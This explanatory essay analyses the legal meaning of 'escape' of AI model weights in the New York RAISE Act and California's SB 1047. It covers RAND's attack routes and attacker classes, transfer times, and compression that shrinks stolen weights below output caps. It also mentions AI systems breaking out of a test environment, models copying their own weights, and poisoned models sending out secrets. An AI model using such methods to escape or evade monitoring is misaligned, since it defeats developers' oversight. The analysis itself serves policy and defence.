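# What it means for AI model weights to escape, and why the word is ambiguous in law and policy

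## Model weights, their copies and the places they are kept

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. Developers store them in files, and anyone with a full copy of those files can run the model without the developer. Lawmakers have begun to write rules about the loss of weights, and some of these rules use the word "escape". One is in a 2025 New York bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, contains the bill's text, which gives large developers 72 hours to tell the state about certain safety incidents, including "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape of the model weights". The rule covers frontier models, roughly those that cost more than $100 million to train. An incident must be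 reported only if it provides "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, which means at least a hundred people dead or seriously injured, or a billion dollars of damage.

It is unclear what "escape" adds to the five items before it. Theft and misappropriation already cover a person who takes the weights, inadvertent release covers the developer's own mistake, and unauthorized access covers an intruder who gets in, even if they take nothing. Courts generally try to give every word in a statute a separate effect, so "escape" ought to cover something else. The drafters may have had in mind a model that copies itself out, or they may equally have wanted a catch-all for weights that turn up somewhere without anyone knowing how. The grammar slightly favors the self-copying model, since people steal or release weights, while the weights themselves are the subject of "escape".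 But the word doesn't require intent, since gas can also escape from a pipe. A separate item in the same definition also covers a frontier model that autonomously does things no user requested, so the drafters did not strictly need "escape" to cover self-copying.

The bill defines fourteen terms, from "appropriate redactions" to "trade secret", including "model weight" but not "escape". An earlier print on the New York State Senate website has the same six items and also leaves "escape" undefined.

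### Why a copy is enough

A language model turns its input into numbers and puts those numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the values it multiplies by and adds. At the start of training they are close to random and the output is noise. Training software then compares the model's output with the output it should have produced, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. New York's bill similarly defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs, and California's frontier AI law uses almost the same wording (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

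A model's weights contain the results of all the expensive work that went into making it. According to RAND (2024), an American research organization, a rival would need the training data, the algorithmic improvements and the computing power to reproduce the weights of a leading model. The computing alone took thousands of processor-years and a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who already has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, and enough computing power to run the model. A capable engineer might infer the architecture from the weights themselves, and RAND put the cost of running the model at under half a cent for a thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The safeguards that a developer runs around its own service, such as monitoring and account bans, do not apply to a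 copy of the weights run elsewhere.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts model weights with an AI company's research know-how, which sits in code, chat messages, documents and people's heads and can leak in a conversation. Weights are a discrete digital object that no engineer could memorize. A company can, at least in principle, say where they are and gather them onto a small number of guarded servers.

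Copying a file of model weights leaves the original in place and unchanged, and the developer's service carries on as before. The words "theft" and "escape" are misleading here because both suggest that something has gone missing. The only sign of the copying may be the transfer itself, which an attacker can hide. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, describes several ways to do this in ATT&CK, its catalog of attackers' methods. Attackers compress and encrypt the data, then send it in fixed-size pieces that stay below alert thresholds, or at hours when the traffic blends in with ordinary activity. They may also move it to another account on the same cloud service or carry it out on a removable drive.

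The developer cannot undo the loss as it could by changing a stolen password, because it cannot alter a file that someone else holds. Deleting its own copy would not help. Even if the holder returns a disk, nobody can show that no second copy exists. In 2024, RAND reported that leading models had already leaked irreversibly at least once, and arguably twice, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

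### Size and transfer time

The one physical obstacle to copying a model is the size of its file, which is the number of weights (usually called parameters) multiplied by the number of bits each one occupies. A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each takes up 16 trillion bits, or 2 terabytes at eight bits to the byte. Compressing the weights to 4 bits each, which is common but loses some precision, reduces the file to half a terabyte.

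Transfer time is the file's size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. The 2-terabyte file is 16 trillion bits, so at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second it takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, to transfer. At 10 megabits per second, a hundredth of that speed, it takes about 18.5 days.

| Connection speed | 2 terabytes (16 bits per weight) | 0.5 terabytes (4 bits per weight) |
|---|---|---|
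| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |

These figures are for one uninterrupted transfer at full speed. An attacker who used several routes at once could finish sooner, and one who sent the data slowly to avoid notice would need longer.

Two terabytes of weights fit on a portable drive that any electronics shop sells, but sending that much data over a network is conspicuous. RAND treats the size of frontier models as an advantage for the defender because it makes unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent. The fourth of the five security levels in RAND's scheme includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights. A cap of about half a megabit per second would stretch a 2-terabyte transfer to a year and a 500-gigabyte transfer to three months,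 though it would not stop someone from copying the weights onto a portable drive. A commercial model also has to be online all the time and send its answers somewhere, which RAND names as a serious constraint on how far a developer can isolate it.

### Where the copies sit

All this would be simpler if there were one copy in one vault. In practice a developer makes many copies in the ordinary course of work, and they sit in several kinds of place:

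- Training runs write checkpoints, which are saved states of the weights, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of computation. A late checkpoint is very nearly the finished model.
- Storage systems hold the finished weights, together with backups and the variants that researchers produce when they train the model further.
- The servers that answer users each need the weights in memory, or a share of them where several machines split one model. The developer's own staff may use a separate set of servers.
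- Much of this hardware may belong to a cloud company, from which the developer rents it.
- Partners and customers sometimes run a model on their own premises, and outside evaluators test models before release. Some evaluators need only an account and never touch the files. An organization that runs the model independently has to have them in some form.

Many copies of a model's weights are stored outside the developer's offices, so the developer's controlled environment is better understood as the machines, accounts and premises, owned or rented, on which the developer decides who can read or copy the weights. The glossary in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalog from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly defines an internal network by who controls its security, and adds that an organization may control such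 a network without owning it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a similar approach to unreleased models. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, the code calls for a registry of every device and location that stores the model's parameters, and for measures against copying them to unmanaged devices. The code also restricts physical access to data centers as another way of controlling who reaches the machines.

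A copy in a rented data center on another continent can be inside the controlled environment, while an engineer at the company's headquarters who copies the weights to a personal laptop has taken them out of it. California's law addresses insiders too, requiring large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized transfer "by internal or external parties".

Permission also comes in degrees. A customer may be allowed to query the model, a researcher may be allowed to run experiments on it without being allowed to read the raw files, and a very few people may be allowed to move them. RAND observed that most work with weights does not require open-ended read access to the whole file. It recommended that, from the third of its security levels upward, even authorized staff reach the weights only through software that makes illegitimate copying harder. Access is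 harder to control when a customer runs the model on its own machines, because the customer's staff administer those machines. The developer then depends on the contract and any technical locks supplied with the files to limit who reads them.

### Exfiltration and deliberate release

In computer security, the established word for data leaving a system without permission is exfiltration. NIST's catalog defines it as "the unauthorized transfer of information from a system". This definition doesn't require a thief or a motive, and it doesn't depend on what happens to the information afterward. MITRE's ATT&CK uses the word more narrowly, for cases where an adversary "is trying to steal data". The *Exfiltration* entry in ATLAS, MITRE's companion catalog of attacks on AI systems, applies the same idea to AI artifacts.

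The difference between the two definitions matters for AI. An employee who breaks the rules by sending weights to the wrong server, but means no harm, has exfiltrated them in NIST's sense but probably not in MITRE's. NIST has a second term, information leakage, for an intentional or unintentional release to an untrusted environment, and it fits that employee at least as well. NIST's definition of exfiltration also doesn't specify who or what makes the transfer. The glossary in NIST's *Appendix A List of Acronyms* describes authorization as access privileges granted to "a user, program, or process". A program can therefore have or lack permission to move data, so a model that copied its own weights out without permission would meet NIST's definition. It is less clear whether the model would count as an adversary under MITRE's.

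Neither definition binds a court interpreting a state law. NIST's *Glossary*, an online collection of the agency's terms, warns readers not to treat most of its entries as "official" or "preferred" definitions for any particular field. The two definitions are good evidence of how security professionals use the word, but a legislature can use it differently.

Both definitions exclude transfers that the developer has approved, some of which are routine. NIST's *information exchange* entry describes the movement of data across a system's boundary for a business purpose, which would include sending a model to an evaluator under contract. California's law does not count such a transfer as deployment if its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

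The largest approved transfer is an open-weight release, in which a developer publishes the weights for others to download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) places it toward the far end of a spectrum that starts with models a company keeps entirely to itself and passes through paid access over the internet. Before publication, the developer can update safety filters, cut off a user or shut the system down, but it can't do any of this to copies that people have downloaded. Anyone with a copy can alter the model, remove its safety training, host it themselves or pass it on, and the developer can't monitor what they do or undo the release.

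An open-weight release has much the same physical result as a successful theft, because copies end up in unknown hands and no one can recall them. A release may even spread the weights more widely, since a thief may keep them to himself. The difference is that the developer permits a release. That is a good reason not to call open-weight releases "exfiltration", but it doesn't show that they are safe. RAND also points out that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public.

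### Five views of escape

"Escape" has no standard meaning, and people who use the word disagree about who has to move the weights and how much has to happen to them. Some use it to mean theft by hackers or by insiders who abuse their access. Others include any loss of control over the copies, even by accident. A third group reserves the word for something the model does, above all copying its own weights out of the controlled environment. A fourth view, specific to law, is that an escape should count only once it has caused harm. The broadest view also counts copying a model's abilities, by training another model on its outputs, as taking the model, even though no file of weights moves.

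## The view that escape means theft by hackers or insiders

Security engineers tend to treat the loss of weights as theft. Weights are a file of numbers that can't leave a server by itself, so somebody has to get into the machine, read the file and send it elsewhere. That person has a motive, a budget and a way in. On this view, escape should be defined by who the attackers are and which routes they use, because a developer can act on that information. A company that knows how a thief got in can patch the flaw, cancel the password or vet its next hire more carefully, but it can't tell which of these is needed if it knows only that its weights "escaped".

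Naming the attacker also makes security promises easier to check. No system is secure against everyone, so a promise only to keep weights "secure" means little. A developer can test a promise to stop ten professional hackers with several months and a million dollars, at least roughly, by hiring hackers to try to steal the weights.

Most of the vocabulary for this view comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which covers the "theft, copying, or mimicry" of frontier models' weights. The report doesn't set out to define escape, so people who read "escape" as theft are using its terms for a different purpose. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including government security officials and senior staff at frontier AI companies. It catalogs attack routes and provides a scale of attackers and a matching scale of defenses.

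### The routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 "attack vectors", meaning techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine categories. For most of them, it found evidence of use against a real system. It included a few others because several experts privately vouched for them, or because most of the experts who commented thought they were new but likely.

| Category | Number of vectors | Example |
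|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the victim has not patched |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Using a backdoor in the login software |
| Bypassing the security system altogether | 3 | Finding a less protected copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Writing a prompt that makes the server run code |
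| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Tapping a communication line |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Breaking into a data center |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with code that the developer uses |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

Stolen credentials are among the most common routes to theft. An attacker who logs in with an employee's password looks to the system like that employee. If that account can't access the weights, the attacker can use it to reach other accounts with wider permissions. Operation Aurora, a campaign that took trade secrets from Google and other American companies, began with targeted phishing (messages that trick chosen people into opening a malicious link or giving up a password).

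Software flaws let an attacker skip the login. Some are old and the victim never patched them, while others are "zero-days", which the software's maker doesn't yet know about. RAND counted almost 30,000 reported vulnerabilities of critical severity over about a decade. States and large criminal groups look for flaws in software that nearly everyone uses, because a single flaw lets them attack many targets.

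An attacker can also reach a developer through the equipment it buys, the servers it rents, the code it uses that outsiders maintain, or the vendors it shares information with. Any of these may be less secure than the developer itself. Criminals reached development machines at Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company, through an outside cloud provider, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026).

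Physical attacks range from a $180 USB cable, which can give an attacker full remote control of the device it plugs into, to an armed break-in or a military takeover of the site. Attackers can also bribe or extort an employee, or get their own candidate hired. RAND's list of human routes includes even access that the organization itself has approved.

Under AI-specific attacks, RAND's catalog includes model extraction and model distillation, in which an attacker works from the model's answers and doesn't need to open the stored files. RAND had reason to include them, since a developer worried about rivals has to guard against both, but they make the catalog broader than the everyday meaning of theft.

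Attackers usually combine several techniques. They may use one to get into an office computer, another to reach the servers from there, and a third to evade monitoring as they take the weights out. RAND therefore counts a technique as successful if it directly helps an attacker toward the weights, even if it doesn't deliver them. Strong defenses against one category of attack don't make up for weak defenses against another, because a thief needs only one complete path to the weights. For example, a thief could bribe an administrator even if the software were perfectly secure.

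### Five classes of attacker and five levels of defense

Not every attacker can use every route. RAND sorts attacks into five "operational capacity" classes by the resources behind them. It also defines five security levels, each of which is the protection a system would need to stop attacks in the class with the same number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the full class definitions in their 2026 follow-up.

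| Class and level | Attacker | People and time | Budget | Some defenses at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 | Access logs, multifactor login |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks | $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months | $1 million | Copy-resistant software, an insider-threat program |
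| 4 | Leading state groups in standard operations | 100 people, a year | $10 million | Hardware limits on output, encryption of weights during use |
| 5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, years | $1 billion | Complete network isolation except for production use |

The budgets are upper limits for a single operation. Attackers in the fourth class also have years of accumulated infrastructure and a state's legal protection, and the leading countries can run more than 100 such operations a year. The fifth class covers only the most capable states' few highest-priority operations. Each security level should include all the defenses of the levels below it. Systems at levels 3, 4 and 5 should also have two, four and eight independent layers of security, respectively, on the assumption that a strong attacker will get through some of them.

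Insiders differ from the other attackers in the third class. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a crime syndicate but may already have access to the relevant systems. RAND grouped the two because defending against them costs about the same, though it concedes that the measures only partly overlap. Level 2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count an insider who passes material to an unauthorized party as acting "without authorization", even if the insider's own login is valid, but a court may read the phrase differently.

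The experts agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the upper ones. Some thought level 3 was enough to stop any attacker, while others said no system could ever be much of an obstacle to the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should be authorized to access the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, and others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND itself concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5, and that off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

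Classes of attacker are more useful for planning than for deciding what has happened. Before an attack, a developer can choose which class it wants to stop and buy defenses to match. Afterward, it may not know which class it faced, because a state agency can use the same stolen password as an amateur. A definition of escape based on the class of attacker would therefore depend on something the developer is unlikely to know. The attacker's budget also has no bearing on whether the weights have left the controlled environment.

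### Standards and promises since 2024

Later work often uses RAND's scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same five classes to the theft of research know-how, for which they list 44 attack vectors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group that is drafting a technical roadmap and a standard for the highest level. Its more than 50 participants include chip suppliers, data center operators and decision-makers from AI companies. The first revision of a level 5 standard starts with the measures that take years to arrange, such as building facilities and buying hardware. A founding author of the scale has also called for a national sprint toward level 5, in an essay published by IFP, a Washington think tank.

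The US standards agency NIST released a draft analysis of AI data center security in 2026. In it, NIST looks for threats and gaps in the protection of machines built to train and run models, according to the law-firm alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The draft follows from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers.

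*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports what more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research think the field should do next. They ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first, and tamper-resistant hardware modules for storing weights also made the top ten. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies selling the kind of security services it recommends, so the ranking is better evidence of what worries the field than of what it should buy. The paper also calls for harmonized terminology. RAND offered a shared vocabulary two years earlier, but the people who use it still don't think they have one.

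Developers' own commitments also name an attacker. In 2024, RAND found that companies' voluntary safety frameworks tied security to the danger of each model but didn't yet include concrete plans for security measures. By the time of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers had committed to securing their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insider threats, nearly the exact name of RAND's third class. Others had made no public security commitment.

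A promise of security at the third level doesn't cover state operations, which make up the two classes above it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and says that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would probably take years. It adds that companies may be unable to do this alone, partly because they lack the classified threat intelligence that governments have.

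Such a promise also leaves out accidents, because it concerns only attackers. A developer could keep it fully and still lose control of its weights because an employee copied them to the wrong place.

### How compression changes the transfer

Model weights are supposed to be harder to steal because the files are large. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of that protection remains if the thief compresses the file first.

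Brown and colleagues imagine an attacker who has already broken into a server that answers users' questions and can read the unencrypted weights. The attacker is not in the building and can't plug in a portable drive. The defender inspects everything that leaves the server, so the attacker has to hide the weights in what look like ordinary answers, sent to accounts the attacker controls. The chance of discovery is the same each day. Brown and colleagues count discovery before the last piece is out as failure because they assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it.

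Companies compress models to run them more cheaply, but usually by no more than about fourfold, since the compressed version has to work quickly. A thief can accept a file that needs time-consuming repair before it works. Brown and colleagues report that this allows 16-fold to 100-fold compression with little loss of quality, and might shorten a theft from months to days.

Decent evidence supports the lower end of that range, but it comes from a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model scored 56.5% on a standard multiple-choice test before compression and 54.9% after compression and repair. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, but going from 16 bits per weight to the 1.15 they report is closer to 14-fold. At about 28-fold, the score fell much further, to 48.4%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing. The repair used only about 0.01% as much text as the original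 training.

Results for larger models are less clear. A model with 7 billion parameters dropped from 70.5% to 48.5% when compressed to roughly a tenth of its original size, although it received only a twentieth as much repair training as the smaller model. Brown and colleagues suggest that 160-fold compression might work for a model with 70 billion parameters, but they measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and did not run full tests of the model's performance. Frontier models are larger still, and may or may not compress better.

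The effect on transfer time depends on how much the server normally sends out, since that is where the attacker hides the data. Brown and colleagues give figures for a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, an attacker with up to 200,000 accounts and hidden data making up as much as a tenth of the traffic to them. Those limits, together with the 32-fold compression they assume, imply the following minimum times:

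| What the service sends its users | Uncompressed weights | Weights compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 16 years | 6 months |
| Text and images | 4 months | 4 days |
| Text, images and voice | 6 days | 4 hours |

An attacker with a tenth as many accounts would need ten times as long. The first row shows why compression matters. If the chance of discovery is one in a thousand each day, as Brown and colleagues assume, an attacker has about a 1 in 400 chance of going unnoticed for 16 years, but about a 5 in 6 chance of going unnoticed for six months. These odds are rough at best, because the calculation doesn't make discovery more likely when the attacker is more active, and it ignores the computing needed to compress the file on the victim's machines.

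Compression also weakens the cap on outgoing data that RAND proposes for level 4. At half a megabit per second, 16-fold compression cuts the time needed to steal a 2-terabyte file from a year to a little over three weeks, and 100-fold compression cuts it to less than four days. A developer could lower the cap further, but the cap must still leave room for the answers customers pay for.

The speed of a leak affects what the defender can do about it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes fast leaks that finish before anyone can step in from slow ones that take months or years. By the time a slow leak finishes, the stolen model may have lost its value.

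Brown and colleagues describe a defense that helps after a theft. A developer can hide a watermark in the weights to record when and on which server each copy was made. In their test, the watermark survived further training of the model, but they didn't try to remove it deliberately, as a careful thief would. The developer can use the watermark to identify which copy was stolen, and so where to look for the weakness, but not who stole it.

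### The record of thefts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that there were no confirmed and publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. Attackers had broken into other systems at leading companies, including Microsoft's email. No confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights appears to have become public in the year since.

The one or two leaks that RAND had counted by 2024 don't contradict this if a leak is different from a theft, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists "theft or leakage" as two ways for closed weights to get out. The report may also have left out the earlier cases because they involved Meta and Mistral, which publish the weights of many of their models anyway. Either way, someone can say that escape has never publicly happened or that it happened years ago, depending on whether they define it as theft or as loss of control.

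The absence of confirmed thefts is also weaker evidence than it sounds. A developer may not know that someone has copied its weights. RAND notes that most long-running intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the public never learned of the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about. A state that had stolen a frontier model would have little reason to announce it, and the victim might also prefer to keep it secret. The public record would probably look much the same if one or two secret thefts had occurred, though none of this shows that any has.

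### Mistakes, and acts with no human thief

Suppose an engineer accidentally makes a storage folder public and strangers download the weights from it. RAND's catalog lists incorrect configuration, but as a weakness for an attacker to exploit. The strangers haven't broken into anything, and some may assume that the developer meant to publish the file. A supporter of the theft view could still call them thieves. Even then, nothing would count as an escape until the first download, so a developer required to report escapes would not have to report before then that the file was public.

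In their study of research know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name employees who let information slip in conversation or at conferences as a major risk that technical controls alone can't address. Weights can't slip out in conversation, but an employee can send a file to the wrong server by mistake. The theft view doesn't count that as escape unless someone else takes advantage of it.

The view also fits poorly when no person decides to take anything. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its AI systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). If a system like that copied its own weights to an outside machine, it might well use routes from RAND's catalog, such as a stolen password or an unpatched flaw. But it would be much harder to place on the scale of attackers, which measures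 people, months and dollars.

Security engineers have started to account for attacks by the model itself. Gekker and colleagues list "AI self-attacks", in which an advanced AI system attacks the infrastructure that runs it, among the problems that need study. One approach is to treat the model as another insider, with legitimate access to some systems and none to others. This is useful for defense, since a cap on outgoing data slows a model as much as it slows a spy. But calling the model's escape "theft" is less accurate, because theft normally implies that someone obtains the stolen property, and a model that copies itself may not be working for anyone.

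Some cases fall in between. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an adversary might poison a model's training data so that the model later gathers and sends out secrets when triggered. The theft view fits this case fairly well, because a person planned the theft and the model carried it out. But the developer might discover only that its model had sent data to an unknown machine, and might never learn whether anyone had arranged it.

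The same difficulty would arise if a developer found its weights on a file-sharing site, with no sign of how they got there. An intruder, an employee or a careless contractor could be responsible. The New York bill would give the developer 72 hours to report, but an investigation into the cause could take months. The developer would know that strangers had its model, but under a definition based on theft it could not say whether the weights had escaped.

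## The view that any loss of control over the copies counts, accidents included

On the broad view of escape, a model's weights have escaped once people outside the controlled environment hold a copy that the developer didn't agree to give them. It doesn't matter whether a spy took the copy, an employee posted it or an engineer made a folder public by mistake.

The main argument for this view is that what strangers can do with a copy doesn't depend on how they got it, so a law meant to limit the danger has little reason to leave out any cause. A more practical argument is that a developer can report sooner if it doesn't have to find the cause first. If only theft had to be reported, a developer would also have an incentive to call a doubtful case an accident, or not to investigate it very hard.

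In 2023, seven AI companies accepted something close to this standard in voluntary commitments to the White House. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of a bill on frontier models, reproduces the companies' statement that weights should be "released only when intended and when security risks are considered". Any unintended release would violate this condition, regardless of who caused it.

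The argument goes slightly too far in treating every loss as equally risky, because the cause of a loss gives some clue to who has the weights. A foreign intelligence agency will probably keep a stolen copy to itself, while anyone can download a copy left in a public folder. It isn't obvious which is worse. This is a reason to ask developers who seems to hold the copy, but it doesn't justify exempting accidents from reporting.

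### The wording from California to New York

California's version of the broad view lists causes. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to report safety incidents to the state. By April 2024, its definition of an incident included the six terms that New York later used, from "theft" to "escape" of the model weights.

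The April text limited its list of six events to models that might be dangerous. It left out any model with a "limited duty exemption", which a developer could claim if it could reasonably rule out that the model had a hazardous capability, such as helping someone build a weapon that causes mass casualties. For the models it covered, losing control of the weights counted whether or not the loss made anything more dangerous. The drafters had clearly considered a risk condition, because they put one on the item about a model's autonomous behavior but not on the item about weights. Autonomous behavior counted only if it "materially increases the risk of a hazardous capability being used".

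The same text separately required developers to guard against "inadvertent release or escape of the model weights from the developer's custody", as well as theft, misappropriation and malicious use. Both passages remained in the California Legislature's version of June 5, 2024.

Both changed two weeks later. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, sets out the committee's amendments, which removed the exemption, partly because developers had to claim it before training the model. On its own, that would have extended the list to every model under the bill, but the amendments also required that the incident be one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". They also shortened the security duty, cutting the passage that contained the words "from the developer's custody". The list remained in the bill that the California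 Legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the next month.

In March 2025 the New York Assembly member Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act, which MultiState's *The RAISE Act* describes as "inspired by" SB 1047. The bill kept SB 1047's six terms in the same order but reworded the condition. The companion bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), has the same wording. By the time both houses passed the act in June 2025, the definition also covered any known case of critical harm. New York later amended the act.

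| Version | What limits the list | "From the developer's custody" in the security duty |
|---|---|---|
| California, April 16, 2024 | Only models without an exemption | Yes |
| California, June 5, 2024 | Only models without an exemption | Yes |
| California, committee amendments, June 18, 2024 | Incident "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" | No |
| California, as passed in August 2024 | Same as the committee amendments | No |
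| New York, March 2025 | Incident "provides demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" | No |
| New York, as passed in June 2025 | Same as March 2025 | No |

In California the incident must have increased the risk, whereas in New York it must provide evidence that the risk is higher. Suppose a developer expels an intruder who has reached the server that holds the weights but hasn't copied anything. The intrusion may not have increased the risk of a catastrophe, especially if the developer then fixes the flaw that let the intruder in. But it could be evidence that the risk had been higher than anyone thought, so it arguably meets New York's condition but not California's.

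California's definition was also ambiguous. It covered an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm occurring by means ..." any item on the list. If "occurring" modifies "incident", the definition requires an actual theft, release or escape, but if it modifies "harm", an event that only makes a future theft more dangerous might also count. New York's drafters removed the ambiguity by requiring an incident "of the following kinds".

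The bill analyses discussed here don't explain what "escape" means. The Senate Judiciary Committee spent several pages comparing definitions of "artificial intelligence", reasoning that lawmakers should first agree on what they are discussing, but it repeated the security duty's phrase about escape from the developer's custody without explaining it. The Assembly committee explained its changes to "developer", "full shutdown" and "derivative model" but not the meaning of "escape", although its amendments removed the one phrase that indicated what the weights would escape from. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the bill, covers incident reporting in a single sentence. Other committees also considered SB 1047, so an explanation may exist elsewhere in the record.

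### What the six terms cover

Each of the other five terms has a reasonably clear ordinary or legal meaning, and they overlap a good deal.

| Term | Does it depend on intent? | Do the weights have to leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Yes, the taker's | Yes |
| Misappropriation | Usually, at least knowledge of wrongdoing | Not always |
| Malicious use | Yes, the user's | No |
| Inadvertent release | Only in that nobody intended the release | Yes |
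| Unauthorized access | No, it depends on permission | No |
| Escape | Unclear | Probably |

"Theft" is an awkward word for copying, because the traditional crime requires an intent to deprive the owner of the property, and the owner of a copied file still has it. Modern trade secret laws expressly cover copying. A court would very likely read "theft of the model weights" to include copying, since hardly any theft of weights would count otherwise.

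In trade secret law, misappropriation includes disclosing a secret despite a duty to keep it, so it covers people who already had a copy, such as a partner who receives the weights under contract and passes them to a friend. SB 1047 refers to the section of California's Civil Code that defines both trade secrets and misappropriation, though only to explain what developers could redact from published documents.

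Malicious use doesn't require anyone to gain or move a copy of the weights. An employee could use the weights for a cyberattack without taking them off the company's servers. Unauthorized access doesn't require a copy either, and it can happen without bad intent, as when a curious contractor opens a folder without permission.

The term "inadvertent release" covers ordinary accidents, but it is ambiguous. "Inadvertent" could mean that nobody meant to publish the weights, or that somebody meant to publish them but was mistaken about something important, such as whether the model had passed its safety tests.

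### Possible readings of "escape"

The rule that every word in a statute should have some effect narrows the possible meanings of "escape" but still leaves three plausible readings.

"Escape" could be a catch-all for any way that weights get out, which would suit the purpose of the broad view. But that would make most of the list unnecessary, since theft and inadvertent release would also be escapes. A court could avoid this by reading "escape" as "any other escape", though the drafters could easily have written "or other loss of control" if they had wanted that.

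"Escape" could also mean an accident without a culprit, such as when a faulty backup program copies the weights to a public server or a disk that should have been wiped turns up in a secondhand shop. "Release" doesn't really fit these cases because it suggests that someone let the weights go, even if by mistake. On this reading, "escape" has a small but separate use.

Lawyers have long used "escape" for things without a will of their own. In *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case of 1868, water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbor's mine, and the House of Lords held the owner liable for the escape without proof of personal carelessness. In *Read v Lyons* (1947), the same court defined an escape, for this purpose, as movement from a place the defendant occupies or controls to a place outside it. Escape "from the developer's custody" has nearly the same structure. Nothing suggests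 that the California drafters had these cases in mind, but the cases show that a lawyer could use "escape" without thinking of a runaway machine.

On the third reading, "escape" means that the model copies its own weights out. This reading also gives the word a meaning separate from the terms around it, and English grammar slightly favors it. But the drafting history points the other way. When SB 1047's drafters meant that a model might act for itself, they said so plainly. The June 5 text doesn't use "escape" where it tells developers not to start training if an individual, "or the covered model itself", might be able to use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. New York's act also doesn't use the word where it requires developers to describe how they test whether a model could "evade the control" of its developer or user.

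The phrase "inadvertent release or escape" in the early California texts also supports the accident reading. "Inadvertent" may well apply to both nouns, which would make an escape something the developer failed to prevent rather than something anyone set out to do. This doesn't rule out a model that copies itself, since its developer presumably wouldn't have intended that either. "Escape" most likely means that weights leave the developer's custody without permission, whether or not anyone can say who was responsible. The rule against redundant words is a weak objection to this reading, because the drafters accepted some overlap when they listed theft, misappropriation and unauthorized access together.

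For many incidents the answer won't matter. New York's act starts the 72-hour reporting period when a developer has facts that support "a reasonable belief that a safety incident has occurred". A developer that finds its weights on a public website can reasonably believe that one of the six events happened, even if it doesn't know which. It still has to explain why the incident qualifies, but it could truthfully say that the weights are public and that it never agreed to publish them.

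### The LLaMA leak and other unplanned releases

The best-known leak of weights is hard to describe with a single word from the list. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Meta gave those it approved a copy under a noncommercial research license. About a week later, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link from which anyone could download the files. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but by then people had spread them widely.

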